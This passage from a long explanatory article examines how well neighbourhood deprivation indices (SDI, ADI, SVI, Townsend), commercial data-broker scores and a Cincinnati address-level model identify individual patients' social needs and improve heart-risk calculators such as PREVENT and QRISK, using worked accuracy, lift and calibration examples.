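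That definition is lenient because it counts a child as correctly classified even if their tract is in the lowest fifth and their ZIP code is in the next one up. Hogan and colleagues also found that the errors hardly affected the overall relationship between neighbourhood and illness. Each step up the five-part ranking was associated with a 21.7% lower admission rate with tracts and a 22.0% lower rate with ZIP codes. But when they used z-scores, which count standard deviations from the average, the drop was 35.1% with tracts and 28.5% with ZIP codes. They concluded that ZIP codes are probably acceptable for studying correlations in large datasets if researchers use fifths or percentiles.

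This conclusion doesn't extend to a tool that scores individual children, where the errors can't average out.

Insurance data often give even less precise locations. To protect privacy, one large US database of insurance claims gives only the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code, and only where at least 20,000 people share them. The 2025 SVI study found 886 such areas with residents, so each has more than 370,000 people on average. Using an SVI for each area, the study found that patients in more vulnerable areas tended to have more serious illnesses. But an area that size can include both the richest and the poorest parts of a city.

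A dataset may also have the clinic's address instead of the patient's. In *Validity of Area-Based Social Risk Indices Used at Higher-Level Geographies*, Hendrix, Gladish and colleagues (2026) examined how well the SDI, the SVI and a corrected version of the ADI represent patients' risk and health outcomes at five geographic levels, using both patients' and clinics' addresses. Their work is relevant to researchers who can't get patients' exact locations, but a developer who can geocode home addresses has little reason to use an area larger than a tract.

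PREVENT uses ZIP codes even though the Robert Graham Center also publishes the SDI for census tracts. A ZIP code is easier for a doctor to type in and doesn't require geocoding.

### What PREVENT does with a ZIP code

To use the SDI, software must match the ZIP code to the census area that approximates it, then convert that area's rank from 1 to 100 into a tenth. A ZIP code ranked 50 is therefore grouped with one ranked 41 but not with one ranked 51. As of April 2025, preventr still used SDI scores from the 2015 to 2019 surveys, although scores for 2018 to 2022 now exist. A neighbourhood that changed quickly may therefore have an outdated score.

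PREVENT is a family of equations covering five outcomes, including stroke and heart failure, for women and men, over 10 and 30 years. Each of those 20 combinations comes in five versions. The base version has no optional inputs, three others add one input each (a blood sugar measure, a urine test for kidney damage or the SDI), and the fifth adds all three. *An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* counts 100 sets of coefficients. A doctor who enters a patient's ZIP code therefore switches to a different equation, in which the weights on age, blood pressure and the other inputs can also change.

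This is one reason entering a ZIP code can lower an estimate. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, calculated the risk of heart attack and stroke for 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Of these patients, 99.6% had an SDI value. Including it lowered the average score compared with the base equation, but only among patients who were not Black.

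Every version of the equation multiplies each input by its coefficient, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, x. The estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^−x), which always lies between 0 and 1. Moving from the lowest tenth of the SDI to the highest adds a fixed amount to x, which multiplies the patient's odds (the chance of having the illness divided by the chance of not having it) by a fixed factor.

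That factor can be calculated from the risks Krishnan and colleagues published for an average 50-year-old woman, 1.6% at the lowest SDI and 2.0% at the highest. Her odds rise from 0.016 / 0.984 = 0.0163 to 0.020 / 0.980 = 0.0204, a factor of about 1.25, which is equivalent to adding about 0.22 to x. The same calculation for a man gives a factor of about 1.33.

The factor does not depend on a woman's other results, but its effect in percentage points does.

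| Woman's ten-year risk at the lowest SDI | Odds | Odds × 1.25 | Risk at the highest SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.0163 | 0.0204 | 2.0% |
| 6.5% | 0.0695 | 0.0869 | 8.0% |
| 15.0% | 0.1765 | 0.2206 | 18.1% |

The second woman has mild hypertension, and the SDI raises her estimated risk past the 7.5% threshold for starting drugs straight away. The SDI can move a woman across this threshold only if her estimated risk would be between about 6.1% and 7.5% in the least deprived areas.

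The choice of threshold affects statin eligibility much more than the ZIP code does. Wright and colleagues looked at 36,430 patients who were not taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. With a threshold of 7.5%, 9,541 of them were eligible under the older American equations and 2,079 under PREVENT. Lowering the threshold for PREVENT to 3% would make 27.5% more patients eligible than under the older equations. Testing whether the SDI makes PREVENT's predictions more accurate requires data on who later became ill.

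### QRISK and the British postcode

British doctors use a similar calculator called QRISK, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It has included a measure of area deprivation since its first release in 2007, sixteen years before PREVENT, and its developers added self-identified ethnicity in 2008. Wright and colleagues note that the current version, QRISK3, uses both.

The calculator uses the Townsend score, a British index of material deprivation from the 1980s. It looks up the score for the census output area around the patient's postcode, which has about 300 residents, compared with about 10,000 in an average US ZIP code. Because fewer people share each score, a small poor area is less likely to be averaged in with richer surroundings.

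If the doctor leaves the postcode blank, QRISK's online calculator assumes an area of average deprivation, while PREVENT switches to an equation without the SDI. A patient from a very deprived area will then usually get a QRISK score that is too low. In England the usual threshold for offering a statin is 10%, so a patient whose risk is just above that could score below it.

### Scores sold to insurers and hospitals

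Commercial data companies hold records on individuals, so they can distinguish between neighbours, which an area index cannot do. A hospital or insurer typically sends a company a list of names, addresses and dates of birth. The company matches these to its own files, which may include property deeds, past addresses, court records and purchases, and returns a score for each person.

In July 2018, an article by Marshall Allen of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, brought these products to public attention. He reported that LexisNexis, a data company, used 442 non-medical attributes to predict a person's medical costs. It drew on 78 billion records from more than 10,000 sources, including data on bankruptcies, criminal records, property and neighbourhood safety. Allen also described assumptions that data brokers made about particular groups, such as that a woman who had recently changed her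 name might be newly married and about to have an expensive pregnancy.

The insurers told Allen that they used such information to find customers who needed help. LexisNexis and others said that nobody should use it to set prices, but a scientist at one company told him, "I can't say it hasn't happened". The article showed that the companies had the data and that customers had little way of finding out how anyone used it, but it did not document an insurer raising a particular customer's premium because of a score.

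In 2019, Politico reported that companies were selling scores of patients' risk of opioid addiction or overdose to doctors, hospitals and insurers without the patients' consent. Brokers' data can also be inaccurate. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 groups of consumers that 19 data brokers had put together for advertisers, and found that the groups were often inaccurate. These groups were based largely on web browsing, so the result does not show that health scores are equally poor, but buyers still should not assume that a broker's facts about a person are correct.

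Commercial scores have weaknesses that an area index avoids. A vendor can confuse two people with similar names, and it has little data on some recent immigrants and young adults. Buyers usually can't see how the vendor weights its inputs, so they can't reproduce a score by hand, as anyone can with PREVENT.

Some people in the industry now recommend a more limited use of place data. Ryan Bosch, a doctor who co-founded Socially Determined, a company that sells social risk data, argues in *How community data can guide care without labeling patients* (2026) that a neighbourhood pattern can show a Medicaid team where to offer help, but that the team should then confirm each person's needs and measure what happens after a referral. The data then help the team decide whom to ask, and a wrong guess leads to an unnecessary conversation.

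### A model for every address in Cincinnati

A third approach is to score the building where a patient lives. In *Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio*, Hartlage, Duan and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk of a child's hospitalisation at each of the city's 77,077 residential addresses. They used admissions from July 2016 to June 2022 at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which handles about 95% of children's admissions in the county. They matched 81.5% of these admissions to an address, for a total of 10,085 admissions at 5,704 addresses. About 5% of the city's addresses had one admission and 2.4% had more than one.

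The model uses 30 features of each address. Nineteen describe its census tract and include census figures and eviction filings. The other 11 describe the property and its immediate surroundings. They include the property's type, age and market value, the number of health-related housing code violations (for mould or pests, for example), and the number of crimes police recorded within 200 metres. The median address had 48 violent incidents within that distance over the six years.

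Hartlage and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the addresses into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a property has more than two code violations. The forest estimates the risk at an address from the number of admissions at the addresses most often grouped with it.

A building can have many admissions simply because many children live there, so the team built two versions. One predicts total admissions at an address, and the other predicts admissions minus births, using birth records as a rough guide to how many children live there. A family house with five admissions and one birth would score 4, while an apartment block with five admissions and 20 births would score −15.

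The team subtracted births instead of dividing by them because most addresses had none. But a house with no children and no admissions then scores 0, while a house where two healthy children were born scores −2, so the childless house appears riskier for a child in the training data. Birth records also miss children who moved in after birth. Hartlage and colleagues acknowledge that families' moves are a major problem for this version and that property type still strongly influenced it.

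Code violations and nearby violent crime were the most important features in the first version. Five features were in the top ten of both versions: market value, code violations, violent crime, the year the property was built, and the share of homes in the tract built before 1970. Importance measures how often the trees used a feature to split the addresses. A high importance does not mean that repairing a violation would keep a child out of hospital. Violation counts based on complaints also depend partly on who complains.

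The relationship between market value and risk depended on how risk was defined. More valuable properties tended to have a higher risk in the first version but a lower risk in the birth-adjusted version, probably because large apartment buildings are worth more than houses and also contain more children.

The two versions often disagreed about which addresses were in the riskiest 2.4%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Single-family homes made up 30% of the addresses that only the first version flagged and 86% of those that only the birth-adjusted version flagged.

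The model matched the six years of data closely, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98 for finding addresses with at least one admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen address with an admission has a higher score than a randomly chosen address without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But only 56% of the addresses the model flagged had had an admission, because admissions are rare.

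Hartlage and colleagues also used the scores to predict which addresses would have an admission in the following year, when there were 1,534 admissions at 1,050 addresses. The AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75. Ranking addresses by their past number of admissions gave 0.68, so the housing and neighbourhood data improved the forecast. The 0.98 mostly reflects how well the model fits the past. The team says that it needs to check for overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data, before anyone uses the scores to forecast. It could not test the birth-adjusted version on the following year because it lacked newer birth records.

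Address scores help a city choose which homes to inspect because they show differences that a tract average hides. Avondale has one of the highest child hospitalisation rates in Cincinnati, but in its tracts the model put only 11.0% to 18.4% of addresses in the city's riskiest 7.4%. If an index marked the whole neighbourhood as high-risk, more than four in five of the addresses it marked would be ones the model did not flag.

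The case for applying the scores to an individual child is weaker. Hartlage and colleagues suggest using the first version to choose addresses for help across the city and the birth-adjusted version to assess a child whose address is known, but they have not yet tested either version on individual patients. They also say the scores protect privacy because many addresses share the same score. But about 70% of the addresses are single-family homes, where a score in effect describes one household.

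Cincinnati Children's has become more cautious about this use. In 2016, its *Child's Home Address Can Help Guide Health Care* presented a patient's address as a reliable addition to, or substitute for, screening every family of a child with asthma. In the hospital's 2026 account of the new model, *New Research Tool Maps Child Hospitalization Risk at the Address Level*, the researcher Cole Brokamp says the aim is not "reducing a child to an address".

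The model also generally performed worse in the parts of the city with the lowest share of white residents. Hartlage and colleagues divided the addresses into four groups by the share of white residents in the census block, then compared sensitivity, the proportion of truly high-risk addresses that the model flags. The largest gap was in the birth-adjusted version, where sensitivity differed by 0.14 between the groups with the highest and lowest shares. A gap of that size means missing about 14 more of every 100 high-risk addresses.

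The team notes that researchers often use a limit of 0.2, borrowed from employment law, but still calls a difference of 0.14 "concerning". One possible cause is housing type, since single-family homes make up 78.1% of addresses in the group with the most white residents and 60.5% in the group with the fewest. Parcel records contain little about individual flats, so a child in a damp basement flat and a child in a renovated one upstairs can have almost identical data. Foster children were also probably under-represented, because the team removed admissions that listed the county's social services office as the home address.

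## Testing whether an index finds the people in need

The most direct way to test an index is to find out which patients have a need and check whether they live in the areas it ranks as deprived. Researchers have done this with groups ranging from 234 surgical patients to 1.74 million Slovenians, and their results differ widely. The SDI identified 32% of the people with food, housing or money problems in one American study and 60% in another, but it was less useful in the second study.

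### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose 2,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a particular need, such as too little money for food. The clinic flags the 2,500 patients who live in the most deprived quarter of areas, and 800 of those have the need.

| | Has the need | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived quarter of areas | 800 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| All other areas | 1,200 | 6,300 | 7,500 |
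| All patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the need whom the clinic flags: 800 of 2,000, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the need whom it leaves unflagged: 6,300 of 8,000, or about 79%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the need: 800 of 2,500, or 32%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it: 6,300 of 7,500, or 84%.

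The clinic would miss 1,200 people who have the need and wrongly flag 1,700 who don't.

These percentages mean little without a comparison with chance. If the clinic picked 2,500 names at random, about 500 of them would have the need, giving a sensitivity of 25% and a positive predictive value of 20%. The flagged group contains 1.6 times as many people in need as this random group. Analysts call this ratio the lift. A lift of 1 means that selecting people by address finds no more of those in need than selecting them at random.

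Overall accuracy, the share of patients the clinic classifies correctly, can be misleading. Here it is 71%, but a clinic that flagged nobody would classify 80% of its patients correctly.

### How many patients the index flags

In late 2019 and early 2020 the insurer Humana surveyed members of its Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits) about food, housing, transport, utility bills, money and the condition of their homes. In *Assessing area-level deprivation as a proxy for individual-level social risks*, Brown, Franklin and colleagues compared the answers of 77,503 members with the SDI, the ADI and the Neighborhood Stress Score, a seven-item index that leaves out housing. For each index, they flagged the members in the most deprived quarter.

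Sensitivity never exceeded 42% for any need or index, and specificity ranged from 62% to 87%. The ADI had the highest sensitivity, at 35% to 42%, and the Neighborhood Stress Score the lowest, at 25% to 32%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ADI did better because it has 17 inputs. A simpler explanation is that it flagged 31% of the members, while the Neighborhood Stress Score flagged 20%. Each index's sensitivity was roughly 4 to 12 percentage points higher than that of a random draw of the same size.

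Positive predictive values ranged from 8% to 70%, mainly because some needs were much more common than others. About 8% of members reported a housing problem, while 55% reported at least one need. In the invented clinic, if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the positive predictive value falls from 32% to 9% when 5% of patients are in need and rises to 65% when 50% are. A positive predictive value measured in one clinic therefore won't hold in another where need is less common.

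Overall agreement was misleading here too. The Neighborhood Stress Score had the highest agreement, 77%, for housing and transport problems, but flagging nobody would have matched 92% of the answers about housing.

Cottrell, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data*, studied 36,578 patients of community health centres, which mostly treat people on low incomes. They flagged patients in census tracts with an SDI of 75 or more. Of the 10,858 patients who reported a problem with food, housing or money, 60% lived in these tracts. Brown and colleagues found 32% for the same index and the same needs.

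But 58% of all the health-centre patients lived in the flagged tracts, so choosing the same number of patients at random would have reached 58% of those in need. Specificity was only 43%. Among flagged patients, 30.7% reported a need, compared with 29.7% of all patients. The index was little better than random selection, and its sensitivity was high because health centres tend to be in deprived areas.

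Brown and colleagues give another reason for the difference. The members they studied were older and mostly white, so their hardship more often came from medical bills or a fixed income, which people in any neighbourhood can face.

A deprivation index is less able to distinguish people in need when all the patients are poor. *Social Risk at Individual vs Neighborhood Levels and Health Care Use* (Knox, Tucher and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,527 people who had joined Medicaid through Kaiser Permanente in northern California. It used the Neighborhood Deprivation Index, which covers income, education, occupation and housing. In the index's most deprived quarter, 40.1% of people reported trouble with money, food, housing or transport, compared with 33.8% in the other three quarters combined. By those counts, the most deprived quarter contained 42% of the enrollees and 47% of those with a need,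 while 2,631 people in need lived elsewhere.

### Tracts and patients in the Bronx

The most favourable American figures come from Telzak, Levano and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants*. They analysed 45,279 patients of a Bronx health system who had answered a ten-item questionnaire in 2018 and 2019. The SDI had a positive predictive value of 78%, a specificity of 83% and a sensitivity of 54%, and the SVI did almost as well. They conclude that both indices are an adequate but imperfect proxy for a person's needs in the most deprived tracts, and close to chance in other tracts.

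Those percentages are shares of census tracts, however. Telzak and colleagues classed a tract as having high need if at least 19.3% of its patients reported a need, which was the average rate. So 78% of the most deprived tracts had a rate of need that was average or higher. That is useful to a city deciding where to open a food pantry, but it doesn't give the chance that a resident needs food.

In the paper, 3,214 of the 13,851 patients in the most deprived third of the SDI ranking (23.2%) reported a need, compared with 12.4% in the least deprived third. Although need was more common in the most deprived tracts, more than three-quarters of patients there reported none. Counted by patient, sensitivity was 38% and specificity 71%.

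The table sets these figures beside those from the three studies above.

| Patients | Index | Share flagged | Need among all | Need among flagged | Sensitivity | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage members | SDI | 25% | 46% | 58% | 32% | 1.3 |
| Bronx patients | SDI | 31% | 18.5% | 23.2% | 38% | 1.3 |
| California Medicaid enrollees | Neighborhood Deprivation Index | 42% | 36.5% | 40.1% | 47% | 1.1 |
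| Health-centre patients | SDI | 58% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 60% | 1.0 |

Going down the table, the share of patients flagged and the sensitivity both rise, while the lift falls. A developer who compared only sensitivities would choose the setting where the index improved least on random selection.

In the Bronx, the ADI failed even to identify which tracts had more need. Patients in the third of tracts it ranked most deprived reported needs less often (16.0%) than those in the third it ranked least deprived (17.6%), probably because the index depends on home values.

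### What patients report

*Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* (Bensken, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) is the largest American study and had the weakest result. It used the 2021 records of 1,330,201 patients from the same network of health centres that Cottrell and colleagues studied. Only 244,155 of these patients (18%) had answered questions about their needs, and a quarter of those reported at least one need.

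Bensken and colleagues tested the SDI, a version of the ADI calculated relative to each state, and the Material Community Deprivation Index. For each index, they found the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity in 70% of the patients who had answered, then applied it to the remaining 30%. The AUCs were 0.47 to 0.49, no better than chance. Accuracy was 63% to 68%, lower than the roughly 75% that would come from flagging nobody.

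Part of the problem may be how the health centres asked patients about their needs. The centres chose their own questionnaires and asked at different points in a visit, sometimes on paper and sometimes in person. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, differences between health systems accounted for 38% of the variation in whether a patient reported a need. Some of the apparent differences in need therefore probably came from how the centres asked, which would make any real link between need and neighbourhood harder to detect.

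Reluctance to answer could completely hide a link between deprivation and need. In the invented clinic, suppose that half of the 800 people in need in the deprived quarter do not report it, while everyone in need elsewhere does. The clinic would record 1,600 people in need, 400 of them in the deprived quarter. Sensitivity would appear to be 25%, the figure expected by chance, when it is really 40%.

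There is some evidence that people in deprived areas are harder to survey. Schultz, Linhares and colleagues (*Insult to Injury*, 2025) offered a 45-minute telephone interview to 1,049 patients awaiting cancer surgery in Connecticut, and 387 completed it. Those who did not take part were more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods and to be non-white or Hispanic. The other surveys also missed many people. About half of the Medicaid enrollees answered, and only 20% of the Humana members the insurer reached gave answers complete enough to use.

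The cancer study also suggests that neighbourhood deprivation is more closely linked to some needs than to others. Food insecurity affected 14% of patients in areas at or above the 75th ADI percentile and 2.5% of patients elsewhere. Most of the other 26 topics in the interview showed no clear link with neighbourhood deprivation.

An index can do better when tested against a more thorough measure of need, though the result is still modest. For *Neighborhood- and Patient-Level Socioecological Determinants of Health Assessed Before Major Surgery*, researchers at Yale asked 234 patients 88 questions each and tested how well two indices identified those with the highest total scores. The AUC was 0.667 for the SVI and 0.626 for the ADI. With so few patients, the SVI's figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75. More than 90% of the patients were white, and most lived in areas that were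 less deprived than average, so the study provides little evidence about poor city districts.

Questionnaires also misclassify people. *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* compared the short screening questions in medical records with longer reference questionnaires. For food insecurity, the short questions had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 92%. For financial strain, their AUC was 0.62, within the range that area indices reach. A study that uses a short question about financial strain as its standard may therefore attribute some of the question's errors to the index.

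People who report a hardship also don't always want help with it. Cottrell and colleagues found that 35.5% of the 2,561 health-centre patients whom clinics had asked about this wanted help with the problem they had reported. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance* covers problems among American veterans, including loneliness, housing and legal trouble. For the typical problem, 47% of those who reported it wanted support. Some veterans also wanted help with problems they had not reported, and only 42% of those who wanted help with housing had reported a housing problem. An index can therefore look better or worse depending on whether researchers test it against reported problems or against the desire for help.

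### Smaller areas in France and Slovenia

Bryere, Pornet and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices*, obtained better results than most of the American studies. They compared seven indices, for areas averaging about 2,000 residents, with the circumstances of 9,598 people who had attended health examination centres in north-west France. They counted people as deprived if at least two of these applied: having no diploma, having no job, having difficulty paying for food, rent or electricity, and having state health cover for people on low incomes. About one in ten people met this definition.

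The three best indices had AUCs of about 0.71 to 0.72. One of them was the Townsend index, which the British heart-risk calculator QRISK uses. The worst index, a material deprivation score first designed in Canada, had an AUC of 0.53. All seven indices were poor at identifying people without a diploma.

In the French data, flagging more areas found more of the deprived people but also wrongly flagged more people who were not deprived. Flagging the most deprived fifth of areas on the Townsend index caught 51% of the deprived people, with a specificity of 80%. Flagging the most deprived two-fifths caught 75%, but specificity fell to 54%. Which cut-off is better depends on whether it does more harm to miss someone or to flag someone wrongly.

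With the stricter cut-off, about 23% of flagged people were deprived, roughly twice the rate in the whole sample. This lift is much larger than any in the American table. The definition of deprivation may be one reason, since it required hardship in two respects and included income and work, which census indices measure best. Food insecurity that follows a sudden job loss is harder to detect in a five-year average. The health centres also aimed to attract people in precarious circumstances, so the sample was not typical of France.

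Researchers can test an index in Slovenia without a survey of needs, because the census links official records for the whole population. Lokar, Zagar and Zadnik (2019), in *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis*, calculated a deprivation score for each of 1,739,865 people aged 16 and over. They then used the same items to calculate area scores at five geographical levels.

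| Area | Average residents aged 16 and over | How well it separated deprived people from others |
|---|---|---|
| Polling station district | 561 | AUC of 0.600, the best of the five |
| Settlement | 291 | Weaker than polling station districts |
| Municipality | 8,285 | Close to chance |
| Administrative unit | 29,998 | Close to chance |
| Statistical region | 144,989 | Close to chance |

Settlements are smaller on average than polling station districts, but they did worse because Slovenia treats each city as a single settlement, the largest of which has more than 230,000 adult residents. Areas can therefore be small on average even when many of the people live in a few huge ones. American ZIP codes are closer in average size to the municipalities than to the polling station districts.

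Even with areas as small as polling station districts, 13% of deprived Slovenians lived in the least deprived fifth of areas, compared with the 20% expected if deprivation were unrelated to place. Lokar and colleagues attribute this to low segregation in a country with little income inequality, and they expect smaller errors in most other countries. The argument is sound in principle, since an area index can't distinguish between rich and poor neighbours, however small its areas are. But indices in the United States, which is far more unequal, have not clearly done better, perhaps because the studies there rely on patients' own reports. Lokar and colleagues also found that area and individual scores mostly linked the same cancers to deprivation, so an index that classifies people poorly can still be useful for research on populations.

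### Asking only the patients in deprived areas

Some health organisations have considered a compromise, two-stage screening, in which staff question only the patients who live in deprived areas. The questionnaire identifies people whom the index wrongly flagged as in need, and staff question fewer patients than they would if they screened everyone. Two-stage screening works best when the first test is cheap and misses few cases, because the second test can't recover anyone the first has excluded. An area index is cheap, but it misses the many people in need who live outside deprived areas.

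Vest, Harle and Blackburn (2025), in *Performance of 2-Stage Health-Related Social Needs Screening Using Area-Level Measures*, tested the method on 1,351 primary care patients in Indianapolis and Gainesville, Florida. The first stage flagged patients who lived in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes in their state, and the second used standard questions from the medical record system Epic. Every patient also completed longer questionnaires, which served as the reference.

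Sensitivity for the two stages together ranged from 18% for financial strain to 65% for food insecurity. The food questions alone identified 95% of people with food insecurity. Specificity was above 93% for all five needs, but the questions were already that specific without the ZIP code. Replacing ZIP code poverty with the block group ADI did not help, so the size of the areas was not the only problem.

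The patients the ZIP code stage missed were younger and less educated than those it correctly left out. Patients whose food insecurity or housing instability it missed were also more often from racial and ethnic minorities. A clinic using this method would tend to miss people with less schooling who live in better-off areas.

The first stage would have spared about 40% of the patients from the questionnaire, because the other 60% lived in the flagged ZIP codes. Vest and colleagues write that it would have spared more than half, which overstates the saving. They cite estimates that staff-administered screening costs up to $5 to $8 per patient.

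In a rough calculation for 10,000 similar patients, about 4,000 would be food insecure. Asking everyone would identify 3,800 of them, and the two-stage method would identify 2,600. The two-stage method would save the clinic $20,000 to $32,000 but miss 1,200 more people, a saving of about $17 to $27 for each additional person missed. The estimate leaves out the cost of helping those people, and a clinic with no money to help them gains little by identifying them.

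Defenders of indices reply that in practice the alternative is often no screening. The health centres had questioned only 18% of their patients, while the Indiana and Florida clinics could assign a ZIP code poverty rate to 99.7% of theirs. Brown and colleagues also point out that people who visit a clinic and agree to answer questions may not represent their community, which is a reason to use indices when planning services for an area.

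The strength of the reply depends on the lift. Suppose the invented clinic has enough staff to question only 2,500 of its 10,000 patients. Choosing them at random would find about 500 people in need. Starting with the most deprived areas would find about 630 with the lift seen among Medicare Advantage members, and about 520 with the lift seen at the health centres. The index is a reasonable way to prioritise patients in the first case, but in the second it barely improves on random selection, and the clinic might wrongly believe it had found the patients who most needed help.

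Clinics also have better information than a patient's address. In the Bronx data, 23.4% of Medicaid patients reported a need, almost the same rate as in the most deprived third of tracts. But Medicaid patients made up 57% of everyone with a need, compared with 38% for patients from those tracts. Questioning Medicaid patients would therefore find more people in need per questionnaire than picking patients at random, and would miss fewer than relying on the SDI.

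The strongest case for the index concerns health care use. Knox and colleagues found that enrollees who reported a need had made 28% more emergency department visits in the previous year than those who did not, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. Enrollees in the most deprived quarter of areas had made 26% more than those elsewhere. They conclude that area data are a reasonable proxy when the main concern is emergency care.

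"Proxy" may be the wrong word here. The figure was 27% without reported needs in the model and 26% with them. If the address were standing in for those needs, adding them should have reduced its effect much more. The address seems to carry separate information about emergency visits, perhaps because it reflects distance to a family doctor or hardships that the questions did not cover.

Enrollees with a need had made 33% more mental health visits, while enrollees in the most deprived areas had made 15% fewer. Knox and colleagues suggest that poorer neighbourhoods may need better access to treatment. A planner who used the index to forecast demand from past visits would allocate even less care to those neighbourhoods.

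## Testing what neighbourhood data add to a prediction, and why

An index that is poor at finding patients who lack food or money may still help to predict who will become ill. Developers can check by building a model with and without the index and comparing the two versions on patients whose records they did not use to build either. In most published tests, the index has added little to a model that already uses good clinical data. But older heart-risk equations have underestimated risk in poor areas, and defenders of area data cite this as evidence. Even when an index improves a prediction, that doesn't show whether the neighbourhood made the patient ill.

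### Ranking patients and predicting the right number of cases

Researchers usually report a model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The C-statistic measures this and extends the AUC to outcomes that happen at different times. As with the AUC, 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 8%, about 80 of them should become ill.

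Adding a deprivation index to a model can improve its calibration considerably while hardly changing its C-statistic. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients live in deprived areas, and half the patients in every area have high blood pressure. Outside the deprived areas, 10% of patients with high blood pressure and 2% of the others develop heart disease within ten years. In the deprived areas both rates are 30% higher, at 13% and 2.6%. One model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone, and another also uses whether the patient lives in a deprived area.

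| | Patients | Cases that occur | Cases predicted without area | Cases predicted with area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived areas | 2,000 | 156 | 127 | 156 |
| Other areas | 8,000 | 480 | 509 | 480 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 636 | 636 | 636 |

Adding the area to the model raises the C-statistic only from 0.68 to 0.69, because blood pressure already accounts for most of the model's ability to rank patients by risk. But without the area, the model predicts nearly a fifth fewer cases in deprived areas than actually occur. It predicts the correct total across all patients, so an overall check would not reveal the problem. To find it, a developer has to check subgroup calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk within a particular group of patients.

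### Area measures compared with a person's own circumstances

Limburg and colleagues linked the records of 2.8 million primary care patients to census data and tested how closely each social measure tracks illness on its own. Area indices generally predicted high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than a person's own circumstances did, while education and household poverty were better at predicting death. They fitted 72 models, one for each combination of a measure and an outcome, and tested most of the indices at both block group and tract level. The main models compared the most deprived fifth with the least deprived fifth.

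The Census Bureau reports that, in some comparisons, patients in the most deprived areas were more than twice as likely to have one of the three diseases as patients in the least deprived areas. It concludes that the choice of measure should depend on the outcome.

The comparison slightly favours the indices because the area figures date from 2016 to 2020, close to the diagnoses of 2019 to 2021, whereas patients answered the census survey at any time between 2005 and 2022. A household's income in 2006 is a poor guide to its circumstances in 2020. Timing can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same incomes predicted death better than the indices did.

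The Neighborhood Atlas version of the ADI predicted illness well in many groups but failed to predict high blood pressure in small towns and rural areas, which helps explain why Singh's standardised version was more consistent. The Atlas version was also weaker among Asian patients. Block group data did not clearly predict better than data for the larger census tracts, so a developer who can only get tract data may lose little.

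Limburg and colleagues wanted a general measure of social risk for uses such as adjusting payments, which they distinguish from building a clinical prediction model. For the three diseases, they counted existing diagnoses instead of predicting new ones.

### The Cleveland study

The best-known evidence for adding area data to a heart-risk calculator comes from a study in Ohio. *Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Varies by Neighborhood Socioeconomic Position* (Dalton and colleagues, 2017) followed 109,793 Cleveland Clinic patients who had a cholesterol test between 2007 and 2010. It compared their heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over five years with the predictions of the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American calculator that came before PREVENT.

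The equations underestimated risk among patients from disadvantaged communities, where heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred at more than twice the predicted rate, according to a Cleveland Clinic news release (2017). They also ranked patients by risk less accurately there, with a C-statistic of 0.70 compared with 0.80 in the most affluent communities.

A deprivation index can raise the predicted risks of people in a tract to the right average, but because it gives them all the same value, it can't help a model tell which of two neighbours is more likely to have a heart attack.

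Dalton and colleagues also found that their index of neighbourhood disadvantage accounted for 32.0% of the variation in event rates between census tracts, while the equations accounted for 10.0%. Averaging over the patients in a tract removes most of the individual differences in age and blood pressure that the equations use, so these tract-level figures do not mean that an address predicts one patient's heart attack three times as well as clinical data do. The study also covered only one health system, where affluent patients were over-represented.

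The team then won a $2.2 million grant to build a calculator that combined clinical and neighbourhood data, using records of more than 200,000 patients.

### Adding an index to clinical data

PREVENT, which appeared six years after the Cleveland study, uses newer data than the Pooled Cohort Equations and adds kidney function. According to an editorial published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, it corrects a nearly twofold overestimate of risk by the older equations. An equation can therefore overestimate risk for the country as a whole while underestimating it in poor parts of Cleveland.

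The SDI contributes little to PREVENT's ranking of patients. When PREVENT's developers added all three optional inputs (the SDI, a blood sugar measure and a urine test), the C-statistic rose by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men.

Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, tested area data separately from other inputs. They used four long-running American studies with 26,316 participants, of whom 2,673 had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of coronary heart disease. They linked each participant's home address to schooling, poverty and unemployment figures for the census tract, and also had each participant's own education, income and employment status.

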